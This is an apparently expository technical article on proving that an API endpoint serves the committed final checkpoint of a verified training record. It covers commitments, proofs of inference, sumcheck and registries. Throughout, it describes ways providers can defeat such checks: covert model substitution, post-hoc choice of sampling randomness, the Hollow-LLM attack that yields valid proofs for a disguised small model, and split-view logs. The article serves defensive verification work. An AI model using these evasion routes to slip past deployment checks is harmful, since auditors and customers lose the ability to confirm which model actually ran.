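# Proving that a model API serves the final checkpoint of a verified training record

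## What a proof of training leaves open about the served model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps until the program continues text the way its makers want. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and the final checkpoint is the copy saved when training ends. Inference means running the model on new input. Most users never hold the weights. They send a prompt to an endpoint, which is a network address plus a model name, and get a response. The provider is the party that runs the endpoint, and it may have trained the model itself or may host someone else's.

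Researchers have found ways for a company to prove how it trained a model while keeping the weights and the data private. Such a proof covers training only up to the final checkpoint. A customer who checks the proof and then sends a prompt still has no evidence that this checkpoint produced the reply, because the customer can't see what the provider's machines ran. Closing this gap requires further evidence that the provider used the checkpoint's weights to compute the reply.

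### From a hash to a training lineage

The evidence starts with short fingerprints of very large files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same string. A commitment adds randomness. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message (here, the weights) and ρ is a random string. They require a commitment to be hiding, meaning com leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. A bare hash of the weights is binding but not hiding, since anyone who obtains a candidate file can hash it and see whether it matches. If a commitment is built for proofs, its owner can also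 open it later at chosen positions and show that the revealed values agree with the commitment (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is about where the weights came from. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) start from public weights, prove each step of a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) against a committed dataset, and combine the step proofs into one certificate that a verifier checks in under 200 milliseconds. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use evidence that takes less work to produce. Their trainer writes a signed chain of records, each with a compact sketch of the weights before and after one update. Every record has to begin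 where the last one stopped, and random replays check that the updates follow the declared procedure. Such stages can be linked into a training lineage that runs from a starting commitment to a final one, called C here. If every link holds, the weights committed to in C came from the starting weights by the declared steps on the declared data. That conclusion rests on cryptographic assumptions, and where replays are used instead of proofs, there is also some probability that a few bad steps went undetected.

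### The binding claim

Let W be the weights, x the full prompt, y the response, and r the random numbers that decide which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next wherever the model leaves several possible. Let F be the serving computation, from splitting the prompt into tokens to picking the last token of the reply, at a declared numerical precision. The binding claim for one response says that there are weights W and a random string ρ for which

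Commit(W; ρ) = C and y = F(W, x, r).

A provider has to prove both that W is the committed checkpoint and that the same W produced the output y. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the scores of a reward model (a model that grades other models' answers), uses a separate check for each. One authenticates a weight value against the registered commitment, and the other shows that the computation used the same value. A provider that passed only the first check could own the committed weights but answer with others. Proving only that some weights produce y would not rule out a model that is cheaper to run, because the provider could prove the same thing about that model's weights.

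If the provider can choose the randomness r freely after the fact, the claim excludes only responses that the model could never have produced. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and the server draws r between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" when r is below 0.9. A provider that wants to answer "no" every time can report r = 0.95 every time, and the equation still holds. So r has to be fixed in advance, or at least not chosen by the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider commit to the sampling rule and its secret key together with the weights, the number formats and any hidden prompt that the provider adds to the customer's text. Its guarantee still does not cover a provider that tries many values of its own contribution to the randomness until it likes the result.

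F also needs a precise definition. Processors round after each floating-point addition, and the order of the additions can vary with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch. Two honest runs can therefore differ in the last digits and occasionally in a token, so requiring the equation to hold exactly would reject honest providers. Practical methods either prove the computation for an exact integer version of the model or allow a tolerance.

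The claim covers the arithmetic, not which machine did it. In Song's version, the claim is that the provider holds a record of a compliant computation. Song adds that producing such a record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so a provider saves nothing by doing so. A small model may draft the text if the committed model then accepts every token under the declared rule. Providers already use this technique, called speculative decoding, to speed up honest service.

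### Why a valid training proof fits any response

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) gives the usual statement of a proof of training, which is that a committed model results from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses the same definition for XGBoost, a method that builds models out of decision trees: whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the algorithm derives from it. For a lineage, one can write the statement as Train(W₀, D, s) = W, where W₀ is the starting weights, D the data and s the randomness of training, with the added condition that each of these opens its commitment. The statement doesn't include a prompt x or a response y. Its truth depends on what happened before the first customer sent a prompt, so nothing the provider returns later can make it false.

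A provider could prove the lineage of a model with 70 billion weights and then serve one with 8 billion, and the training proof would still pass every time a verifier checked it. Liu and Sharma's verifier takes the final weights as an input and looks for them on the chain, which works for someone who has downloaded the weights. Their overview of what a verifier can certify has entries for open training and open weights, but none for a user who has only API access.

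Some evidence about a checkpoint does involve inputs and outputs. In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer first commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves how the committed weights score on them. Committing first stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test. But the proof covers only the auditor's sequences, not the prompts that customers send later. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that passes an audit of its claims model and could then switch to another one. They propose a new proof for every query, showing that the model behind the published commitment computed that answer from that input.

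Signatures take less computation than proofs, but they don't establish which model produced a response. Developers can sign model files with a tool such as Sigstore, but Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that this protects the file in storage and does not cover inference outputs. A provider could also sign each response with a note naming the model. Song objects that these receipts come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The signature shows who made the claim, which has some value in a later dispute, but not whether the claim is true.

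### How an endpoint departs from the checkpoint

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a model other than the advertised one. The substitute may be a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy (one that stores each weight in fewer bits), a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. The obvious motive is to save money, since smaller and quantized models need less memory and computation. A provider may also substitute models to manage load, sending a request to another variant when the requested one is busy. Cai and colleagues grant that substitution to manage load may be well intended, though it still breaks the agreement with the customer and spoils any research that relies on knowing the model.

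Song's catalogue includes savings that can leave the stored weights unchanged, such as skipping layers, cutting off the earlier part of a long conversation, shortening the model's hidden reasoning, or returning a cached answer to a similar earlier request. Sorting the departures by the term of the equation they affect makes it easier to see which ones a given check can catch.

| Departure | Who causes it | What changes | Who would want to know |
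|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older model | Provider, to save computation | W | Paying customers |
| Heavier quantization | Provider, to save memory | W, often F too | Customers, and the model's developer if another firm hosts it |
| Undeclared fine-tune | Provider or developer | W | Evaluators and regulators whose tests covered other weights |
| Routing by load | Provider | W, for some requests | Customers, and researchers who need repeatable results |
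| Reseller's swap | Firm between customer and provider | W | Customers and the provider upstream |
| Tampering | Intruder or insider | W or F | The provider itself, and regulators |
| Trimmed context or altered hidden prompt | Provider or reseller | x | Businesses that build on the API |
| Serving bug | Nobody on purpose | F, sometimes x or W | Everyone, the provider included |

A customer who goes through a reseller may not get the claimed model even if the original provider is honest. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which a gateway operator relays traffic and says that its model comes from an upstream company. The customer cannot verify this claim without an additional mechanism. Evidence from the upstream company helps only if it reaches the customer and refers to the customer's own request and response, because the operator could otherwise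 pass along a valid proof about someone else's.

If an intruder alters the weights, the provider is the victim and has every reason to want the change detected. The intruder cannot produce a valid proof of inference against the old commitment, so a provider that checks its own responses would notice. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in a June policy framework that the law should count unauthorised, malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft of the weights.

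Any of these departures may affect only some of the traffic, so verifying one response provides evidence about that response alone. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that sends a fraction p of requests to the real model and the rest to a substitute, and another that recognises well-known test prompts and sends only those to the real model.

Customers may care about something slightly different from the binding claim. Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity requires that, for every prompt, the served distribution of responses lie within an agreed distance ε of the contracted model's, and that the bill match the tokens the service consumed. The distance ε allows for harmless numerical differences. A substitute that behaves almost identically can therefore meet the distributional requirement, but it fails the binding claim because its weights do not open C. The definition also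 covers billing, which the binding claim does not. However, the binding claim gives a yes or no answer for a single response, and a link to the training lineage that comparing behaviour cannot establish.

### One deliberate mismatch and one set of bugs

The best-documented case of a tested model that differed from the released one comes from LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), gave Maverick's LMArena score as 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, attentive testers noticed that this was not the version Meta had released. Three days after the launch, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was customised to optimise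 for human preference (reproduced in Willison 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the ranking.

A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged the tuning in remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May 2025. He said that Meta's team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. The two versions therefore had different weights, and Meta had made them different on purpose. It is harder to say whether Meta meant to mislead anyone, since careful readers could see the word "experimental" in the announcement.

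The ranking, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), requires a provider to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) also lists the image model Seedream 4 on fal.ai separately from the maker's own endpoint because the hosting differs. Written confirmation makes a false statement riskier for the provider, but outsiders still have to trust it. They could check the claim if the provider published a weight commitment at the time of testing and later supplied binding evidence for the released endpoint.

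Bugs can do as much damage to responses without any change of model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of those requests when it began on 5 August and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. The third was a compiler bug that could make a shortcut for finding the most probable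 tokens miss the single most probable one.

Anthropic did not report wrong weights in any of the three cases, but it also did not specify whether the long-context servers held exactly the same weights as the others. The token faults are clear examples of a broken F with apparently the right W. Only comparing the loaded weights with a commitment would have missed these faults, but checking the whole equation, with the declared sampling rule written into F, would have caught them wherever they changed a token. Such a check would have helped Anthropic, because its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which may well be true, but customers had no way to verify it.

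Faults can also arise outside the API, in the products that use it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a later round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and reports that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. The company had resolved all three by 20 April 2026. The binding claim could have been true of every response in that episode even though users were right to complain.

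### Why evaluators ask which version is running

Outside evaluators test a model at one moment, often before release, and their findings then inform decisions about the deployed service. Participants discussed this link extensively at the workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May 2026. According to FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proof of the running version would let an auditor or user check whether the model in service is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified one for which their results no longer hold. Cai and colleagues warn that even modifications such as quantization or fine-tuning might inadvertently affect a model's safety or introduce biases.

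FAR.AI's account calls the problem technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers themselves want protection against insiders and tampering. This seems somewhat optimistic, since the same account describes many of the approaches at the workshop as not yet ready for use at scale. Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would make outputs attributable to a specific set of weights, and now reports a prototype that does this on production inference. The company can use such a system for its own security immediately, but an outside auditor can rely on it only if they can verify the evidence without trusting the company's account of how it was produced.

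Binding an endpoint to evaluated weights also makes the evaluation's results apply to the endpoint, but it does not correct flaws in the evaluation. Luck and colleagues built models that scored above 99% on an audit dataset known to the provider in advance and below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Even a perfect proof that an endpoint serves one of these audited models would not protect customers from its poor performance on fresh samples.

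Three kinds of methods provide evidence for the binding claim. A proof of inference is a cryptographic argument, sent with the response, that a verifier can check without seeing the weights. FlashProve is the most efficient such system Song knows of. Trusted hardware signs a statement about the software an isolated machine has loaded, and in some designs about the weights too, so the verifier relies on the chip's maker and the machine's design. A consistency check compares the endpoint with a reference, either by rerunning logged requests on a trusted copy of the weights or by testing the responses statistically.

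## Matching the training record's weight commitment to the serving commitment

In the binding claim, C stands for both the commitment at which the training lineage ends and the commitment against which a verifier checks a response. These values often differ, because training proofs and inference proofs come from different systems, and each system commits to the weights in the form that suits its own mathematics. If the serving commitment is a different value, C′, a customer may hold a valid training proof that ends at C and a valid inference proof under C′ and still not know whether both concern the same weights.

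### Why the two values look unrelated

The simplest commitment is a file digest, the hash of the whole checkpoint file. A Merkle root is made by hashing the file in pieces, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. A polynomial commitment fixes the polynomial defined by a table of numbers in a finite field (whole numbers below some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p), which allows short proofs about sums and products of the weights. Mixing in randomness makes any of these commitments hiding, so they don't reveal the weights.

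A model with four weights, 2, 1, 0 and 3, is enough to show the problem. The rules in this table work modulo 97 and are far too weak for real use, but they have the same structure as rules used in practice.

| Form | Toy rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| File digest | Read the weights as the number 2103 and take the remainder | 66 |
| Merkle root | Merge neighbours a and b into 10a + 7b, then merge the two results | 29 |
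| Polynomial commitment | Evaluate 2 + x + 3x³ at x = 5 | 91 |
| Hiding commitment, randomness 40 | Add 40 to the polynomial's value | 34 |
| Hiding commitment, randomness 8 | Add 8 to the polynomial's value | 2 |

All five values belong to the same weights. The two hiding commitments differ even though they follow the same rule, because hiding is meant to keep anyone from recognising the weights. A different model, with weights 2, 1, 1 and 3, has the Merkle root 2, which equals one of the original model's commitments. Such coincidences practically never occur with 256-bit values. But a mismatch is proof of different weights only if both values come from the same rule and neither is hiding.

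The committed numbers can differ too. In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer multiplies each weight by a public scale, rounds it to a whole number, reduces it modulo a prime p and pads the table to a power of two. A weight that rounds to −3 becomes p − 3, and p varies between systems. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the inference of open-weight models, uses a 31-bit prime, Song uses a 64-bit one, and Liang and colleagues use one much larger than either. Because of the rounding, several slightly different checkpoints can share one commitment, so the commitment fixes the rounded copy and not the original file.

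### Joining the two

The simplest arrangement is a single weight commitment, C. The training proof ends at C, the provider's inference proofs open C, and the verifier only has to check that the two strings match. This already works within Liang and colleagues' system, where the trainer computes the weight commitment once per checkpoint and every later audit reuses it. Sharing a commitment between unrelated systems is harder because both proofs would need the same prime, rounding and arrangement of the weights in the table. A training proof also tends to need more precision than an inference proof, since the small updates late in a run would be lost to rounding in 8-bit integers.

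Otherwise the provider can leave both values as they are and prove that they agree. It then has to show that there are weights W and random strings ρ and ρ′ for which

Commit_A(W; ρ) = C and Commit_B(Q(W); ρ′) = C′,

where Q is the declared conversion from the checkpoint's number format to the served one. If the two formats differ, the conversion needs its own proof.

The work needed to match the two commitments depends on their forms. If both are polynomial commitments over the same field, the verifier waits until both are public, picks a random point, and asks the provider to show that the two polynomials have the same value there. In the toy example, the polynomials of the original and the substitute differ by x², which is zero only at x = 0, so a random point exposes the difference 96 times out of 97. For 70 billion weights, padded to a table of 2³⁷ entries, the polynomial has 37 variables.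 By a bound that Solberg uses, two different polynomials of this kind agree at a random point with probability at most 37 divided by the size of the field. Sable draws such challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. If the commitments use fields with different primes, the provider must also show that the field elements represent the same small integers.

If C is a file digest, the provider has to recompute the hash of the entire file inside the proof. A 70-billion-weight checkpoint at two bytes per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, which the hash function BLAKE3 needs about 2.3 billion steps to process. Solberg's circuit for BLAKE3 proves one step in 2.8 microseconds, so the whole file would take about 1.8 hours. This excludes the time needed to commit to the circuit's intermediate values, which Solberg has not measured, and a SHA-256 digest would need a different circuit. Still, the provider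 only has to do this once per checkpoint, so even several times as long looks acceptable.

The last option is for someone with access to the weights to compute both commitments and announce whether they match. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, an auditor needs the weights and the random strings used in any hiding commitments, which can't be reproduced without them. This check requires no new cryptography and little computation, but everyone else has to trust the auditor, and the developer has to give an outsider access to closely guarded files.

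### What existing systems commit to

| System | What the published value fixes | Hides the weights? | How often the provider can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system of Liang and colleagues | Rounded weights, as polynomials | Yes | Repeatedly, across audits |
| Sable | 8-bit integer weights; a second digest fixes the other constants | No | Any number of proofs |
| FlashProve | Weights of an integer version of the model | Yes | At most 688,127 batches |
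| FlashProve-Next | Weights in two forms, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule | Yes | Any number of proofs |

Sable's weight commitment is the easiest to connect to a public checkpoint. A published, deterministic program converts the 16-bit weights to 8-bit integers. The provider then extends them with an error-correcting code, builds Merkle trees over the result and hashes the top layers of the trees into one value. Anyone with the checkpoint can repeat these steps. However, the commitment doesn't keep the weights secret, because every proof reveals a few random pieces of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, and so recommends the current system only for open-weight models.

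A verifier who compared only this value with the lineage would miss part of the model. Sable stores each weight as an integer and keeps the scale factors elsewhere, so the integer 3 could represent a weight of 3/16 or 3/4. A second digest covers the scale factors, biases and lookup tables, and the verifier has to match that digest too. Solberg's security theorem also assumes that every committed integer lies between −127 and 127. Recomputing the commitment confirms this for an open model, but a closed model would need a separate range proof at release.

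FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving inference, uses a hiding commitment, which Solberg says is limited to 688,127 batches of proofs. Song's analysis of hash-based commitments explains the limit. Each proof publishes a few positions of the same encoded weights, and once enough positions are public, anyone can solve for the rest. New randomness in each proof doesn't prevent this, because the verifier has to read the fixed data. A group of machines that finished one batch per second would reach the limit in eight days. The provider would then have to publish a new commitment to the same weights. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a change of model, so the new commitment would need its own link to C.

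FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by keeping the opened pieces inside the zero-knowledge proof. Its public identifier, model_id, is a hash of a random salt and three commitments. One covers the weights in the form the proofs use, one covers the raw bit strings the servers load, and one covers the hidden prompts and the sampling rule with its key. A setup proof shows that the proof form is a correct decoding of the raw bits, so it is a worked example of proving a conversion. The proof also requires each row of weights to use the largest scale that fits, because a provider could otherwise quantize the row more coarsely by choosing a small scale. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song produced this proof in about an hour on a consumer GPU and checked it in one minute. But the proof starts from the deployed bits, so if those are an 8-bit version of a 16-bit final checkpoint, someone still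 has to prove the rounding step between them.

Matching model_id to the training record is also harder because model_id covers the hidden prompt that the provider puts in front of the customer's text, as well as the weights. The training record contains nothing about that prompt, so an equality proof has to isolate the weights in model_id. The model_id also changes whenever the hidden prompt does. Song gives prompt updates and weight updates certificates of the same size and form so that outsiders cannot tell them apart. This protects the provider's business information, but it means that every new model_id needs a new proof that its weights still match C.

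Computing the commitment is practical. Liang and colleagues report 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one A100 GPU, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 2.4 to 2.8 hours, once per checkpoint. Song's scheme took 655 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model on a newer GPU, or about 163 seconds per billion. Agreeing on a format is harder, because no common one exists for the end of a training proof and the start of an inference proof.

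### What the lineage adds to a proof of inference

A proof of inference shows only that a response matches what the provider's committed weights would produce. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that when the architecture is public and the weights are private, a provider can declare a large architecture and fill it with weights chosen so that it computes the same function as a much smaller model. The provider can then answer customers by running the small model, at the small model's cost, and still produce valid proofs for the large one. The proof system works as designed and the binding claim is true of every response, but the customer loses out because the service's price or reputation rested on the declared size.

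Gong and colleagues exclude from their attack any deployment whose weights are public or tied to a known reference. For closed models, Song proposes hiding the architecture entirely and basing trust on the official model_id and on published measurements of how much computation various kinds of cheating would save. The guarantee then no longer depends on parameter counts, but customers still need a reason to believe that the official model_id refers to a model worth paying for.

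A training lineage could provide that reason, because it restricts where the weights can come from. Suppose the weights start as random numbers derived from a public seed that the trainer could not choose, and every step follows an ordinary training program. For practical purposes, this excludes the attack, because the provider cannot write in weights by hand and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the required structure by accident.

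This holds only if the verifier also reads the declared program. A program can freeze layers, set weights to zero or stop after zero steps, and a proof that the trainer followed it would be just as valid. A full training history is evidence that someone did the training, but it doesn't guarantee that every reply takes as much compute as the model's size suggests. Trained networks often contain redundancy, and a provider that finds a way to produce exactly the same outputs with less compute may use it without making the binding claim false.

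The attack becomes possible again if the lineage begins at a checkpoint whose training nobody has proved, as is normal at present. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent governance analyses consider zero-knowledge proofs promising for verifying training but not yet practical for the largest models. This is largely because the proofs take so long to generate. Kaizen, an earlier system, took 882 seconds to prove each training step for a network with only 10 million weights, according to Liang and colleagues, and a large language model needs many thousands of steps.

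A provider with a private starting checkpoint could put the hollow structure in it and then prove an honest fine-tune on top. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the base weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, would preserve nearly all of the structure. Full fine-tuning would probably disturb it, but the provider can choose which layers to train and for how long. Akgül and colleagues prevent this by requiring a public starting point, so anyone can examine the base weights and test whether most of the network contributes to its output. The proof of fine-tuning then covers the remaining steps. An unproved starting checkpoint is therefore a serious gap if it is private, but a much smaller one if it is public.

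Testing the committed checkpoint offers partial protection even without a full history. A hollow model scores no better than the small model whose function it computes. A customer who chooses a service by a proved score on fresh test sequences, as in Liang and colleagues' audits, gets the quality the score indicated, whatever the model's true size. Testing doesn't protect a customer who pays by parameter count.

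### From a model name to a commitment

Customers ask for a model by name, but a proof alone cannot establish which commitment that name refers to, so somebody has to publish the connection. Solberg assigns this to a registry, which lists the weight commitment and the digest of the other constants when the developer releases the model. The server must never supply either value, because the provider could then pick a pair that matched the model it was already running. For an open-weight model, customers hardly need to trust the registry, since anyone can recompute the entry. For a closed model, they have to trust whoever made the entry unless it comes with evidence, such as a lineage that ends at C and a proof that C and the listed value agree.

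Most commercial endpoints don't seem to have such an entry. In *Verifiable AI Inference*, a personal survey from May, dcolley (2026) notes that API contracts typically do not tie the billed model to the weights that ran. The survey also mentions Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which connects a weight commitment to a secure enclave's measurement.

A downloadable model is easier to check against a signature than one served through an API. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which presents a framework for recording how people produce and change models, points to an OpenSSF project for signing model files and to Sigstore, which keeps a public log of signatures. It also warns that a malicious download site could show a model next to a signature that belongs to another model. A user who has the file can detect this by checking the signature against it, but an API customer has no file to check.

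An endpoint's name usually outlasts any one version of the model, so the registry needs dates. A useful entry would contain the endpoint's name, the serving commitment and any further digests, the lineage's final commitment, the evidence that they match, and the time the entry takes effect. After an update, the provider adds a new entry. After a rollback, it adds another with the old commitment and a new starting time. It keeps the withdrawn version's entry, because without it nobody could later establish which weights were supposed to have produced the responses between the update and the rollback. In Song's design, updates are public events, and each request belongs to a definite period between them.

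Verifiers have to check these dates as well as the proof. An old version with a known safety flaw still has a valid commitment and lineage, so a provider could quietly return to it and pass every cryptographic check. During a gradual rollout, a provider may serve two versions under the same name for some hours, so each response should come with the commitment it was computed under, and the registry should list both versions as current.

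None of this helps if the provider can show different entries to different people. An auditor could see the evaluated model's commitment while customers saw a cheaper model's commitment under the same name, and everyone would receive valid proofs. A public append-only log makes this much harder. The log's operator arranges all entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root. A client receives its entry and the hashes needed to compute the root from it. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. As the log grows, the operator also has to show that the new tree begins with the old tree's entries, so it cannot alter or remove an earlier entry without detection.

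A dishonest operator could still maintain two logs that both pass these checks, and show one to auditors and the other to customers. To detect this, clients have to compare the signed roots they received or rely on independent witnesses who do so. Two different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the operator, are proof of cheating that anyone can verify. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log service is trustworthy, although they expect model vendors to run some of these services. That assumption is too generous for an endpoint whose provider would profit from substitution, so outside witnesses seem necessary there.

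Someone also has to check the log for changes. A provider could openly add an entry for a cheaper model, serve that model for an hour and then restore the old entry. Every client would see the same history, but a customer who only checked that the current entry was in the log would miss the change. A monitor that watched for new entries under the model's name and requested the lineage behind each new commitment would catch it.

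## Cryptographic proofs that a response came from committed weights

Once a registry connects a model's name to a serving commitment, the provider can prove that a reply came from the weights under that commitment. Anyone who checks this proof of inference has to trust only the mathematics, a hash function, the registry and the checking program. This is difficult because the computation is so large. A model with 32 billion weights performs more than 100 trillion multiplications to process a conversation of 4,096 tokens, and the verifier should be able to check the result in seconds on an ordinary processor.

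### From a reply to equations

The provider publishes the weight commitment before it serves anyone. A customer then sends a prompt and a nonce, a fresh random string that determines the model's random choices. The provider answers at normal speed and makes the proof afterwards. By then it knows the prompt and the reply, so it can run the whole text through the model in one pass instead of one token at a time. If the model's arithmetic is exact, this pass produces, at every position, the same next-token scores as the original run.

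During the pass, the provider records the execution trace, meaning the intermediate values between the prompt and the reply, and commits to it much as it committed to the weights. It has to commit before it learns the random numbers used in the check, because otherwise it could choose false intermediate values that satisfy the check.

An honest trace satisfies a very long list of equations in a finite field. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which translates directly into such equations because it uses only addition and multiplication. The steps in between, such as rounding and softmax (which turns scores into proportions), need lookup tables.

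### Proving a matrix product by sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from 1992, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. As an example, the toy weights from the previous section, 2, 1, 0 and 3, form a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and arithmetic is again modulo 97. The layer's input X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), one for each of two tokens. The provider claims that the product Y = XW has rows (2, 7) and (6, 6).

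The verifier picks two random numbers, here r = 3 and s = 5, and condenses Y into a single value. It multiplies the rows by 1 − r = −2 and r = 3, multiplies the columns by 1 − s = −4 and s = 5, and adds everything up:

(−2)(−4)·2 + (−2)(5)·7 + (3)(−4)·6 + (3)(5)·6 = −36.

The value −36 is 61 modulo 97, but the unreduced numbers are easier to follow. Combining the rows of X in the same way gives (7, −1), and combining the columns of W gives (−3, 15). The sum 7·(−3) + (−1)·15 is also −36, as it must be if Y is correct.

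In a real layer this last sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier doesn't have the weights it needs to compute them. So the provider sends a polynomial. It draws a straight line through 7 at k = 0 and −1 at k = 1, which is 7 − 8k, and another through −3 and 15, which is −3 + 18k. It then multiplies the two:

g(k) = (7 − 8k)(−3 + 18k) = −21 + 150k − 144k².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −21 − 15 = −36. It then picks a random k, say 2, and computes g(2) = −297. Only one multiplication remains to check. At k = 2, the line for X equals −9 and the line for W equals 33, and their product is −297. The 33 depends only on the weights, so the provider proves it by opening the weight commitment. The −9 depends on the layer's input, which is the output of the model's previous step, so the provider has to prove it next.

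If the provider had used the other toy model, with weights 2, 1, 1 and 3, its Y would have rows (4, 7) and (7, 6), and the condensed value would be −32. The provider could send (7 − 8k)(−3 + 14k), which passes the first check because −21 − 11 = −32. At k = 2 this polynomial gives −225. But the commitment still opens to 33, and −9 times 33 is −297, so the verifier rejects. The provider could instead invent a polynomial, but it has to send it before learning k, and two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two of the 97 possible points. Cheating in this step therefore succeeds at most about 2% of the time, and in Sable's much larger field the probability is negligible.

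Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so longer sums need more rounds. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has layers 5,120 numbers wide. Padding this to 8,192 gives 13 rounds. The provider's extra work is roughly proportional to the number of entries in X and W, not to the number of multiplications in XW. For the model's largest matrix products on 4,096 tokens, that means about 160 million operations instead of 580 billion. Matrix products are among the parts that take the least work to prove, even though they take the most computation to run.

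### Rounding and softmax by table lookup

After a matrix product, the model has to shrink large integers back to 8 bits. Suppose it divides 45 by 16 and rounds the result to 3. The provider commits to the 3 and must prove to the verifier that 45 + 8 − 16·3 = 5 lies between 0 and 15. It does this by showing that 5 appears in a public table of the integers from 0 to 15. A 2 in place of the 3 would give 21 and a 4 would give −11, so only the correct answer passes.

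Arithmetic modulo 97 still allows a false answer, though. If the provider commits to 70, the expression becomes −1,067, which is −11 times 97 and so counts as 0. Since 0 is in the table, the provider could pass off 70 as the rounded result. A second lookup has to limit the answer itself to small numbers. The same problem occurs with larger primes. In Sable, a single dot product can reach 2²⁹ and the prime is only about 2³¹, so Solberg bounds every relation separately and tests the verifier with forgeries that would succeed if a bound were missing.

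Softmax works in a similar way. When the model processes a token, attention scores every earlier token for relevance and applies an exponential function to the scores. Sable subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the difference in a table with 2²³ entries, each holding 1,024 times the exponential, rounded to a whole number. For example, the entry for a difference that represents an exponent of −1 is 377. The provider has to show that the difference and result it used form a row of the table.

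It doesn't prove each lookup separately. Suppose the provider looked up the values a₁ to a_N, and the table entry v came up m(v) times. Then

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v),

where the left side adds over all lookups and the right side over all table entries. The provider commits to the counts m(v), a random Z follows, and a chain of sumchecks establishes that the two sides are equal. A value that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can match. This method is called LogUp, and it has one weakness. If the same false value occurs exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains 108 billion lookups, about 50 times its prime, so Solberg divides them into 103 groups that are each too small for this to happen.

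Commitments, lookups and their associated equations make up almost all of Sable's proving work. Attention adds a lookup for every pairing of a token with an earlier one, in each of the model's 64 layers and 40 attention heads. Proving a long conversation therefore takes more computation per token once attention makes up most of the work.

### Opening the commitment and checking the proof

The provider works backwards from the reply. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), the provider uses range lookups to prove that no other token in the vocabulary had a higher score. It then uses sumchecks to carry the claims back through the layers to the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token. The verifier knows the prompt, so it knows which rows the model should have read. The remaining claims are about the committed weights and trace at random points.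 To open the commitments at those points, Sable combines the claims and reveals the encoded data at 153 random places in each column, along with the hashes that connect the data to the Merkle roots.

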